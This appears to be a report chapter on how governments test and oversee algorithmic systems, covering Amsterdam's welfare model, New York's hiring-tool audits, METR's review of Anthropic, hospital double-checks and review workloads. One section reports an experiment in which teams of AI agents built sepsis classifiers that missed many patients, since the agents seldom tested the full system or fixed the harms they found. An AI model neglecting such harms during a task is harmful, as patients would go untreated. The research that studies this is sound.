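The city chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By this measure non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent worse off than Dutch ones, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Comparing the share of flags that were wrong would have led to the opposite conclusion, because that share was higher for Dutch applicants. When one group actually makes more errors in its applications than another, a model generally can't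 equalise all of these measures at once.

The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which governments rarely do. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. For applicants with non-Western nationalities, they gave less weight to applications that had deserved investigation and more weight to sound ones. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But Lighthouse found that the change widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children.

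In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was barely better at picking out the applications that needed investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of its original bias.

According to Lighthouse, the model probably flagged too many people because its threshold score was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, the women's rate would be 22 percent higher. A fair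 model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps 12 more months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found a biased pilot "very difficult to justify".

The tests probably did more than the approvals to stop Smart Check. The data protection officer, the commission and Deloitte all endorsed a project whose model was either biased or about to become so. The city would probably have launched Smart Check if it had relied on those approvals without the tests, and it would probably have stopped at about the same point if it had run the two tests with few of the approvals.

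However, the city ran the tests because it had decided from the start to check for bias, and the team knew the project would be cancelled if it failed. Other authorities made no such commitment. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and the French benefits agency said it had never audited its model for bias. A requirement can therefore be quite useful if it obliges an agency to test a system and decide beforehand which results would end it. Amsterdam's other documents seem to have added little, though the human rights assessment may have influenced the choice of fairness measure.

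The Participation Council deserves some credit for predicting discrimination. But its main objection was that a city should not score people who ask for help, so it would probably have made the same prediction about a model that worked. That objection was political, and no bias test could settle it.

Stopping the model did not end the unfairness, because the screening went back to caseworkers with biases of their own. Amsterdam promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times. The model's entry in the national Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness* in the automatic English translation, marks Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the city's claims that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally than the current process. Amsterdam last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot contradicted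 both claims.

### Checking the checkers in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, the hiring law described earlier, makes private employers pay for a test by an independent auditor. The auditor calculates how often a tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool picks 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

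According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can leave out some historical data as long as the omission is disclosed. Two competent auditors could therefore report different ratios for the same tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (4.6 percent) and 13 notices to applicants (3.3 percent). These low rates don't measure lawbreaking, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer with no report may have broken the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition.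 Outsiders can't tell which, and an employer whose audit would show a bad ratio has the most reason to decide that the law does not apply. American agencies can similarly avoid requirements by arguing that an AI tool is not a principal basis for a decision.

Applicants are not much help in finding violations. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

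The state comptroller's audit of December 2025 reviewed the city's own checks. The city had found one problem across 32 companies, and the audit found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public postings, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

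This is unusually close to a measured detection rate. If all 17 possible violations are real and include the one the city found, the city detected about 6 percent. If only nine are real, it detected 11 percent. The comptroller's staff may also have missed some violations, which would lower the rate. With a sample of only 17, another set of companies could have given a rate several times higher, though almost certainly still a poor one.

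The rate covers only 32 companies, which researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified because the companies had published bias audits. It excludes companies that posted nothing, and any violations among them.

The city agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to look beyond complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to search for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified. The agency will therefore still rely on complaints from job applicants, who seldom know that a tool has ranked them.

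More people may now be available for this work. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, describes more funding and staff at the agency and more aggressive enforcement under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. But New York has been slow to act on audits before. By August 2026, the city had carried out only some of the recommendations from a 2023 audit of its AI governance, City & State New York reported.

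### An evaluator with access to the private version

An outside examiner can sometimes compare an organisation's public statements with its internal ones. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports that include an estimate of how much AI is speeding up its own research. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the August 2026 report.

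Anthropic's public report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

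The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording made an uncertain estimate look clearly on the safe side of the line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low at the time, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An agency that scores a system just under a boundary, like the invented Canadian benefits tool at 49.7 percent, can give the same false impression without writing anything untrue.

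METR had far more access than most outside auditors get. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and surveys of employees. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

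Anthropic could remove any non-public information before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

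Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the argument, but they can see how uncertain the numbers are. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers.

A review may also prompt an organisation to revise its report. When METR reviewed the matching section of Anthropic's February report in May 2026, it expected Anthropic to update the public version, and it anticipated the changes in a second version of its review. An inspector general could do similar work in government by comparing an agency's internal risk assessments with its published inventory entries, and unlike METR would not need the agency's permission.

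### Cost and independence

Outside examination takes time and money that agencies could spend on something else. Amsterdam put the cost of Smart Check at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Most of this paid for building the model rather than testing it, and the total was under a quarter of what the city had hoped to save each year. Still, city council member Elisabeth IJmker asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to meet welfare recipients in person.

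METR's assessment took about 27 working weeks of staff time. Spending that long on each of the 445 high-impact uses in the US federal inventory would occupy more than 250 people for a year. But a typical government system is much simpler than a company's whole research operation. If each examination took a tenth as long, two or three people could examine a random sample of 40 systems in a year.

Who pays the auditor also matters. New York employers choose and pay the auditors who test their hiring tools, and some of the comptroller's 17 potential violations concerned those auditors' independence. Amsterdam paid Deloitte, which approved the project. In the research on company accounts, firms that paid their auditors more for other services were less likely to admit a weakness. These few examples can't prove that auditors are lenient with clients who pay them, and Deloitte may have reviewed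 only what the city asked it to review. Commercial interests can also favor stronger enforcement. Timko and Schmidt, who welcomed the prospect of it in New York, work for a firm that advises employers on these audits.

Public auditors don't depend on fees from the body they examine and usually have a legal right to its records, but they may lack technical skill, as the Australian office acknowledged. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free access to the company's models for the work and needed the company's consent to examine it. Lighthouse also relied on voluntary cooperation, in its case from Amsterdam. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over data on individual applicants, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back totals. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse nevertheless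 thinks the arrangement could become a model for auditing government algorithms without exposing anyone's records.

None of these arrangements works if the agency never records whether the system was right. Amsterdam could count wrongful flags because investigators had checked the flagged applications and recorded what they found. In the hypothetical police force, nobody reads the 400 lowest-ranked tips, so even an auditor with full access and an unlimited budget would find no data on which tips the tool had wrongly ranked low.

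## Naming the person who answers for a risk

The hypothetical police force could add another reviewer to its tip tool's approval process, or it could make one official answer for the 400 unread tips. Governments usually add the reviewer. Critics of extra sign-offs would make one official responsible, because they think people check less carefully when others are checking too. Researchers have tested parts of that claim in hospitals and, recently, in teams of AI agents.

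### How sign-offs can weaken responsibility

Suppose an agency wants a tool that ranks disability claims, and the programme manager, a privacy lawyer, a security specialist and the chief AI officer must all sign the same form, where each can see the others' names. The lawyer assumes the security specialist has tested the software, the specialist assumes the manager has checked its accuracy, and the manager assumes the chief AI officer would object to anything serious. If they are all wrong, all four could sign without anyone having checked whether the tool delays valid claims.

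Signers can reasonably rely on colleagues, as when a lawyer who can't test a ranking model leaves that to someone who can. This does harm when they rely on a check that no one has made, which is most likely when each signer is assigned only part of the system to examine and no one is assigned the whole.

After something goes wrong, the signatures also leave investigators with the problem of many hands. An inquiry can blame the head of the agency, who may never have heard of the tool, or the whole agency, most of whose staff had nothing to do with it. Thompson (1980) argued that both answers distort the idea of responsibility, and would instead ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and acted willingly, then examine excuses such as ignorance. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) argues that the problem also hinders investigating and correcting failures.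 It probably hinders detection too, since an official who expects to have a good excuse has less reason to look for trouble.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to calls for more guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a site less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) explains the three ways this can happen. First, an added component can cause a failure that disables everything. An extra aircraft engine, for example, makes a total loss of power less likely but a fire more likely. Second, people do less when they know that others share the task. Third, people who feel protected may take more risks.

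Guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in one database, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. In AI oversight, each added reviewer with access to case files is another person who could leak them, and an agency might launch a riskier tool because so many people had approved it.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a growing guard force and found that security first rose and then fell as infiltrators joined. Shirking made the decline worse. Overconfidence did no damage alone but left the site more exposed to an insider. But the simulation assumed that managers' capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed, which makes a decline much more likely. Critics thought Sagan had exaggerated the danger. A larger force can also put two people at every critical post. In a transcript from CISAC (2017), Stanford's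 centre for international security, Sagan later described the debate as mostly theoretical and said that good empirical work on insider threats had been lacking.

### The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose a careful checker misses 30 percent of faults. Two such checkers working independently would both miss only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). But if each relaxes because the other exists, and misses 60 percent, together they miss 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6). The agency then pays for two checkers and misses more faults than it would with one careful checker.

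| Arrangement | First misses | Second misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful checker | 30% | | 30% |
| Two careful, independent checkers | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Both relax | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| One stays careful, the other relaxes | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Both careful, but working from the same incomplete file | 30% | 30% | 21% |

If one careful checker misses 30 percent of faults, two checkers together do better as long as each misses less than about 55 percent, the square root of 0.3. With five signers, the break-even miss rate rises to 79 percent. Provided that their mistakes are independent, signers therefore have to become very careless before they do worse together than one careful reviewer, so a little relaxing does not justify removing anyone.

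Checkers often miss the same faults. The last row assumes that the system's owner left 20 percent of the faults out of the file, so nobody can find them by reading it, though one person testing the system could find some of them. Each checker also misses an eighth of the faults that are in the file. A second checker reduces the total missed from 30 to about 21 percent, but adding more readers can't bring it below 20 percent.

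The fourth row supports naming someone. If one person stays careful because they would have to explain the fault, a second checker still helps, even if that checker is fairly lazy.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before patients receive them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The observers recorded whether the second nurse checked independently or had been "primed" by information from the first nurse that could influence the check, such as the dose read aloud. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked looked for errors by comparing the observations with patients' records.

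Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for 93.5 percent of these, which would have looked good in a compliance report, but only 36 of the checks, 1 percent of the required total, were independent. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the plausible range ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. The rule may have helped a little or not at all. Nurses made too few independent checks for the study to show much about their effect.

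For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check, and they did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower with the check. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make, or the nurses who ask for checks may be more careful anyway. The ranges for required and voluntary checks overlap, so the study does not prove that voluntary ones work better. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

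*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of other children's wards, helps explain the primed checks. Two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine, and they met this rule with primed checks, which the researchers called "performative at best". The nurses were short of staff and time, and some saw no point in repeating a check on a familiar patient whose dose had not changed for days.

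Other evidence is more favourable to double-checking. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and rated only three good. In one of these, a study of a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56 percent lower with a double-check. In another, a simulation with planted errors, 33 percent of the nurses who had to double-check caught a wrong dose, compared with 9 percent of those who worked alone. However, the two groups handled different drugs, and the sample was small enough that chance could explain the gap. In an older trial of 129,234 doses, the error rate was 2.12 per thousand with two nurses and 2.98 with one.

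Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that double-checks fail. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, made this point in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, and still recommends using independent checks judiciously. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, advise hospitals to define independent checks, require them only in higher-risk situations, and provide enough staff to do them.

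One survey seems to count against limiting double-checks to high-alert drugs. *Medical error in neonatal units* covers 89 Italian units, and those that set this limit during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as those that double-checked everything. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that double-checked everything, which would be odd if the checks were preventing errors. The units reported their own errors, so some may have been more willing than others to admit them.

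Someone who reviews an AI system by reading the owner's impact assessment and then signing it is doing something very like a primed check. The hospital evidence suggests that if agencies require the signature without giving reviewers time and separate information, most reviews will be completed but few will be independent. It also suggests that an independent second check can be worthwhile.

### Teams of AI agents

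In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on shared responsibility using AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and edit files with little supervision. In one task, the agents built a classifier to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions required it to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No classifier could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

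In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's classifiers than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and at most 5 with the remaining two.

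The researchers then tried various ways to improve the teams. The table shows the average gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points. The sepsis score is the share of cases caught. The second task was a news recommender, scored by the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent in place of the team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
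| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system. The lead could change any file, including the other coders' files. Appointing a safety lead roughly restored the single agent's performance on the sepsis task on average, though it made no difference with the oldest model. Adding review did not reliably help, whether the coders reviewed each other, the manager reviewed everything or each coder had its own reviewer. Nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system.

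Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the transcripts. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to run the complete classifier on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for about three quarters of the gain from having a safety lead on the sepsis task. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but not the behaviours, so this part of the explanation is less certain than the gain itself.

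On the news recommender, the lead alone improved the result by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Agents in ordinary teams found the harm in about 7 percent of runs, compared with 27 percent on the sepsis task, and a lead can't fix a problem it doesn't recognise. The written specification may have helped by making the whole team more cautious.

The experiment is evidence only about software agents. They had no careers to protect, no superiors they feared to contradict and no inquiry to expect, and they all ran on models from one company. Each coder had its own piece and stayed within it, so the experiment is more relevant to divided work than to several people signing off on the same work. The closest match in government is a system that has completed its legal, security and data reviews but that nobody has tried on real cases. The result gives agencies a reason to test having a safety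 lead, preferably one who can order changes to any part of the system.

### Who holds the posts in US agencies

Every large federal agency has a named senior official for privacy and another for AI, but most of these officials also have other jobs. In the GAO survey of 24 agencies, half had made their chief information officer or that officer's deputy the senior privacy official. Others had chosen a general counsel or a head of administration, and few had chosen someone whose main work was privacy.

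A chief information officer has the rank to get a system changed, but also has to deliver systems on time, manage the technology budget and run information security. GAO had previously found that chief information officers did not always manage their existing duties well. The senior privacy officials generally passed daily work to more junior staff. The agency therefore has a named official who answers for the risk, but the people who read the assessments lack that official's authority.

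The law requires DHS and the Justice Department to each have a senior official who leads privacy work. GAO found that both had generally established comprehensive policies for meeting privacy rules and for coordinating with budget and staffing offices. It suggested that Congress consider requiring a dedicated official at the agencies without one. DHS privacy staff told GAO that reporting directly to the secretary made a critical difference, which fits Bamberger and Mulligan's account of the department's first privacy officer. But the staff's own office would gain status from that arrangement, and having comprehensive policies doesn't prove that an agency detects risks well. DHS had its statutory officer throughout the years when three of its agencies bought phone location data without approved assessments.

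Agencies have filled the newer AI posts in the same way. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, 2025) searched public sources on 266 federal agencies up to October 2024. They found 80 named chief AI officers, 71 of whom (89 percent) also held another post, most often chief information officer. Only the Justice Department had appointed someone from outside government, a professor of computer science. Over half of the 80 had worked in technology outside government, but few of them in AI.

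The officers Wang and colleagues interviewed gave sensible reasons for combining the jobs. Someone who already runs an agency's technology knows its systems and can meet a deadline, and a small agency may not have enough AI to keep a full-time officer busy. Officers at larger agencies saw more value in a dedicated post because questions from Congress, auditors and reporters were taking up their time.

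Money was also short. About 65 percent of agencies had not asked Congress for any specific AI funding for fiscal year 2025. Excluding the Defense Department, the agencies that did ask requested an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office, which might pay for one or two experienced staff. Agencies can also draw on general budgets, so those that made no request may still have funded these offices, but the Commerce Department described AI governance as "broadly unfunded".

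The practice continued under the second Trump administration. FedScoop found in agencies' compliance plans that the chief information officers of DHS and the housing department were also their agencies' AI chiefs in 2025, and that the government's personnel office had only an acting AI chief. AI.gov no longer listed the chief AI officers. A claimant may now have to search an agency's own documents to find out who answers for a system.

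Chief AI officers also have two tasks that can conflict. The White House wants them to promote AI, and they are the officials who can waive the minimum practices. An officer judged by how quickly the agency adopts AI has an obvious reason to read a risk assessment generously.

### When another reviewer helps

Defenders of separate reviews reply that the hospital comparison is unfair, because two nurses check the same dose while a lawyer and a statistician look for different faults. They are right that different skills help. Suppose a ranking tool has 100 faults, 60 legal and 40 statistical, and each specialist finds 70 percent of the faults in their own field and none in the other. One lawyer finds 42. Adding a second, equally careful lawyer raises the total to about 55, while adding a statistician instead raises it to 70. An agency that cut the statistician to reduce sign-offs would lose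 28 faults that no lawyer would find.

Expertise helps only if the reviewer has evidence to examine. A statistician can judge from the vendor's summary whether the tool's stated accuracy is plausible, but needs past claims and their outcomes to check whether it is true. Reviewers should also form a first judgement before seeing what the others think. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation, and a junior analyst who sees a deputy secretary's signature on the form will probably hesitate too.

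Reviewers also need the power to stop or change the system. Some privacy offices had some independence and often relevant knowledge, but told GAO they could not always make programmes complete their assessments. In Amsterdam, the tests of the welfare model mattered because Rutger Groot Wassink had the authority to end the project and used it. A reviewer who can only comment may still be useful if the comments reach someone with that authority who has to answer them in writing.

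Where these conditions hold, the agency should keep the separate reviewers and also name one official to answer for the whole system. The official who signs for a high-impact system's risk under OMB's 2025 memo usually comes from the programme. That official therefore knows the work and can change it, but also wants the system to launch. An independent reviewer with separate information is a sensible check on that interest, as long as the signer can't rely on the reviewer's approval instead of examining the system's risks.

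Naming one person may also discourage that person from finding risks. An official who admits a risk may suffer for it, as some executives seem to have done after disclosing weak financial controls. An agency can reduce that fear by treating officials much more leniently for risks they reported early than for risks they should have found and didn't. It would then need a record of what each official examined, such as the test results and cases they read, because a signature alone doesn't show whether someone looked and missed a fault or never looked.

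## Deciding whether to add, merge or drop a requirement

Recording what each official examined would take time, like every safeguard. Bagley complained that lawyers who add procedures rarely estimate how many hours those procedures will take, although anyone can make a rough estimate before a rule passes.

### What a new form costs in hours

A hypothetical oversight office has 4,500 review hours a year, about the working time of three people, to review 300 AI systems. If it divides the hours equally, each system gets 15. If a new form takes reviewers five hours per system to read and ask questions about, ten hours are left for examining the system itself.

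The office could first sort the systems by how risky they look. Spending two hours on each of 270 systems that look harmless would take 540 hours and leave 132 hours for each of the other 30. That is more than three weeks of one person's work, enough to rerun a tool on old cases and talk to the caseworkers who use it.

Suppose also that 30 of the 300 systems would hurt people, and that a reviewer has a 5 percent chance of finding the harm after two hours of work, 30 percent after ten, 40 percent after 15 and 90 percent after 132.

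| How the office spends its hours | Harmful systems that get 132 hours | Harmful systems found, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours on every system | 0 | 12 |
| New form, then ten hours on every system | 0 | 9, plus any that the form reveals |
| Good sorting | 24 | 21.9 |
| Poor sorting | 12 | 11.7 |
| Sorting at random | 3 | 4.1 |

The form is worth requiring only if it finds at least one in seven of the harms that the shorter examination misses. A form that asks a specific question about a common fault could do that, but one that repeats what reviewers already ask is unlikely to.

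Good sorting nearly doubles the number of harmful systems found, but the gain disappears if fewer than about 41 percent of all harmful systems reach the group that gets the long review. If 132 hours gave a reviewer only a 60 percent chance of finding the harm, the break-even share would be 64 percent. A harmful system put in the quick group by mistake gets only two hours of review, and the agency then has a record that a reviewer cleared it, which discourages anyone from looking again. Much of the information used for sorting comes from the system's owner, who usually prefers the two-hour review.

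### When more reports carry less information

A new requirement can also change what people tell reviewers. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) examines this effect in banking. American banks must file a report with the government when they suspect a customer of laundering money. The government can fine a bank for not reporting a transfer that later turns out to be laundering, but it does not fine banks for reporting honest customers.

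In Takáts's model, the government wants to reduce the harm from laundering, while the bank cares only about its profit, so it monitors and reports customers only to avoid fines. The model has five main assumptions:

- A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns little more than whether the bank filed one.
- The government fines the bank only for silence, never for a false alarm.
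- The bank is never certain whether a transfer is honest.
- The bank has to pay to monitor every transfer before it can tell which ones look suspicious.
- Nobody can reconstruct later what the bank knew when it decided.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose 10 of every 100 transfers are laundering, and the bank's monitoring correctly classifies 80 percent of both laundering and honest transfers. Then 26 transfers look suspicious, of which 8 are laundering, and 74 look clean, of which 2 are laundering. Monitoring costs the bank $20 per transfer, and filing a report costs $50. The government catches 10 percent of the laundering that banks do not report.

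| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports per 100 transfers | Laundering among the reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $4,125 | Does not monitor | 0 | 0 |
| $4,125 to $18,500 | Reports what looks suspicious | 26 | 8 |
| Above $18,500 | Reports everything | 100 | 10 |

When the fine exceeds $18,500, the small risk of being fined over a clean-looking transfer outweighs the $50 cost of reporting it. The government then receives almost four times as many reports and can no longer tell which transfers worried the bank. It learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing, and the bank has still paid for monitoring and paperwork.

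Takáts reaches two counterintuitive conclusions. If laundering becomes more harmful, the government should lower the fine, because it will investigate harder and failing to report will already be riskier for banks. In the example, doubling the government's success rate to 20 percent halves the upper limit on the fine from $18,500 to $9,250. The government could also charge banks a fee for each report, since every weak report makes the strong ones harder to find. A $50 fee would double the original limit to $37,000.

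The American record to 2004 fits Takáts's model. Fines and restitution rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001, while federal prosecutions for laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. In 2005 the agency that receives the reports warned that institutions were filing them to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. Takáts called the evidence "scattered". The prosecution figures end in 2003, and the argument assumes that the amount of laundering stayed level, which nobody can measure well. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the 2001 attacks.

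*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found a better result from enforcement in Italy. It compared banks that supervisors had inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they had not. Inspected banks went on to file more reports, including more high-quality ones. The increase came from inspections that led to action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. All four researchers worked at the Bank of Italy, which carries out many of the inspections, so they had an interest in the result. But they had data on the quality of individual reports, which Takáts did not.

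The two results are compatible. Italian inspectors visit the bank, pick out transfers it did not report and ask it to explain why. This weakens Takáts's assumption that nobody can check the bank's judgement afterwards. A bank that can defend a sensible decision not to report a transfer has less reason to report everything.

The model's most useful lesson for AI oversight is that people's errors depend on which mistake has worse consequences for them. Takáts thought that auditors might flag too much after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because the law punished omissions. Yet Rice and Weber found that most companies with weak controls had declared them effective. They also found that companies that disclosed a weakness were more likely to face lawsuits and lose executives, so most kept quiet.

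Agency officials may under-report high-impact systems but over-report the risks of the systems they do assess. Rating a system high-impact brings months of work, and no one fines a programme for leaving the label off, so the model predicts that officials will leave it off, as the bank facing a low fine stays silent. Once staff are filling in an impact assessment, though, adding another risk takes only a sentence, while leaving one out could look negligent later. Requiring agencies to justify low ratings to an inspector would help with under-reporting. To reduce over-reporting, a form could ask for only the few most serious risks, with evidence for each, which works like Takáts's reporting fee.

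### Safety clutter

Industrial safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for requirements that take up time without protecting anyone. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter*, credit the term to a 2018 study by Rae and colleagues, who identified three sources: organisations duplicate checks, apply rules made for dangerous work to harmless work, and specify simple precautions in needless detail. Rae and colleagues also noticed that accidents lead to new safety tasks, but little prompts managers to remove old ones.

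All three sources probably have counterparts in AI oversight. Teams may have to state where the data come from in both a privacy assessment and an AI impact assessment. They may have to answer the same questions about a meeting transcription tool as about a fraud model. A form may require a paragraph on human oversight when the name of the person who can overrule the system would be enough.

Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with experienced construction safety staff and observed 11 building sites. They distinguish work that is worthless in itself from useful work that becomes clutter because it is excessive, irrelevant to the job or hard for workers to use. An impact assessment that nobody outside the programme can find would belong in the second group, and deleting it would be the wrong fix. Raheemy and colleagues also warn that cutting too broadly may weaken real protections.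 They note that no one has yet shown a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries, so the case against clutter rests mainly on the time it takes from other work.

### Where reviewers have run short of time

Twenty-one agencies told GAO they were short of resources for privacy work. Nine of them cited staff shortages, five cited money, and four said their privacy officials had other duties. Seventeen agencies also struggled to hire. The Department of Homeland Security's privacy office, which oversees some of the most intrusive systems in the government, had 35 percent of its posts vacant, and the department said it was getting too few qualified applicants.

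In the hypothetical office, a 35 percent vacancy rate would remove 1,575 hours a year, slightly more than the 1,500 that the new form uses. Either the vacancies or the form alone would cut the time for each system from 15 hours to about ten, and together they would cut it to less than five. A legislature that adds a form to an understaffed office may therefore eliminate most of the examination that the form is supposed to improve.

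Reviewing the rules can also use up staff time, as Canada's six-monthly reviews did. Reevely (2022), in *Let us review the federal rules on AI less often, reviewers plead*, reported that Treasury Board officials were still on the third review when they should have reached the sixth. They suspected that departments were holding back from proposing algorithmic tools because the rules might change within months. Teresa Scassa, a law professor who had criticised the earlier reviews, agreed that a longer interval was reasonable, partly because the few outside experts who comment on each draft were also stretched. She wanted the next review to look at the published assessments, one of which barely explained how the system used AI. That would have been a better use of the small team's time.

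San Diego's surveillance law, the TRUST ordinance, is the clearest case of a review system with more work than it could do. The city council adopted it in August 2022. According to the City of San Diego, staff must write an impact report and a use policy for each surveillance technology and submit both to a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board before the council votes. Departments also had to hold community meetings. The law covered equipment the city already owned and originally gave departments a year to get it all approved.

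StateScoop reported that more than 300 technologies needed review, which works out at about six a week. The definition covered both drones and internet search engines, according to the Times of San Diego, and the police used more than 70 of the technologies. In 2023 the council moved the deadline to September 2026. A city spokesperson told KPBS (2023) that contracts might otherwise expire and disrupt the city's work. The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) reported that when the council amended the law again in 2024, only one technology had completed the process, and it had taken eight months.

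Critics blamed the city more than the law, because the city had never produced a definitive list of its technologies and had long left a seat on the advisory board empty. Both the law and the city were probably at fault. A full board would still have struggled with 300 reviews, but if the city had listed its technologies early, it could have sent the worrying ones first. San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board (2023) itself wanted less administrative work, provided the changes kept the ordinance's goals, and thought an earlier amendment had not solved the problem of volume.

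The 2024 amendments narrowed what the board reviews. According to Courthouse News, they exempted security cameras at public facilities, a police database with information that border officials can also see, and city staff on federal task forces. Exempting the cameras is sensible if they only watch the doors of public buildings. Workload is a weaker reason to exempt the database and the task forces, because sharing police information with federal agencies is one of the things residents would most want someone to review. The mayor's office also wanted to cut the time for each review from 90 days to 60, but board members called this unworkable and the council kept the 90 days, according to KPBS (2024). Council member Elo-Rivera voted against the package, worried about software that "supercharges" technology the council has already approved.

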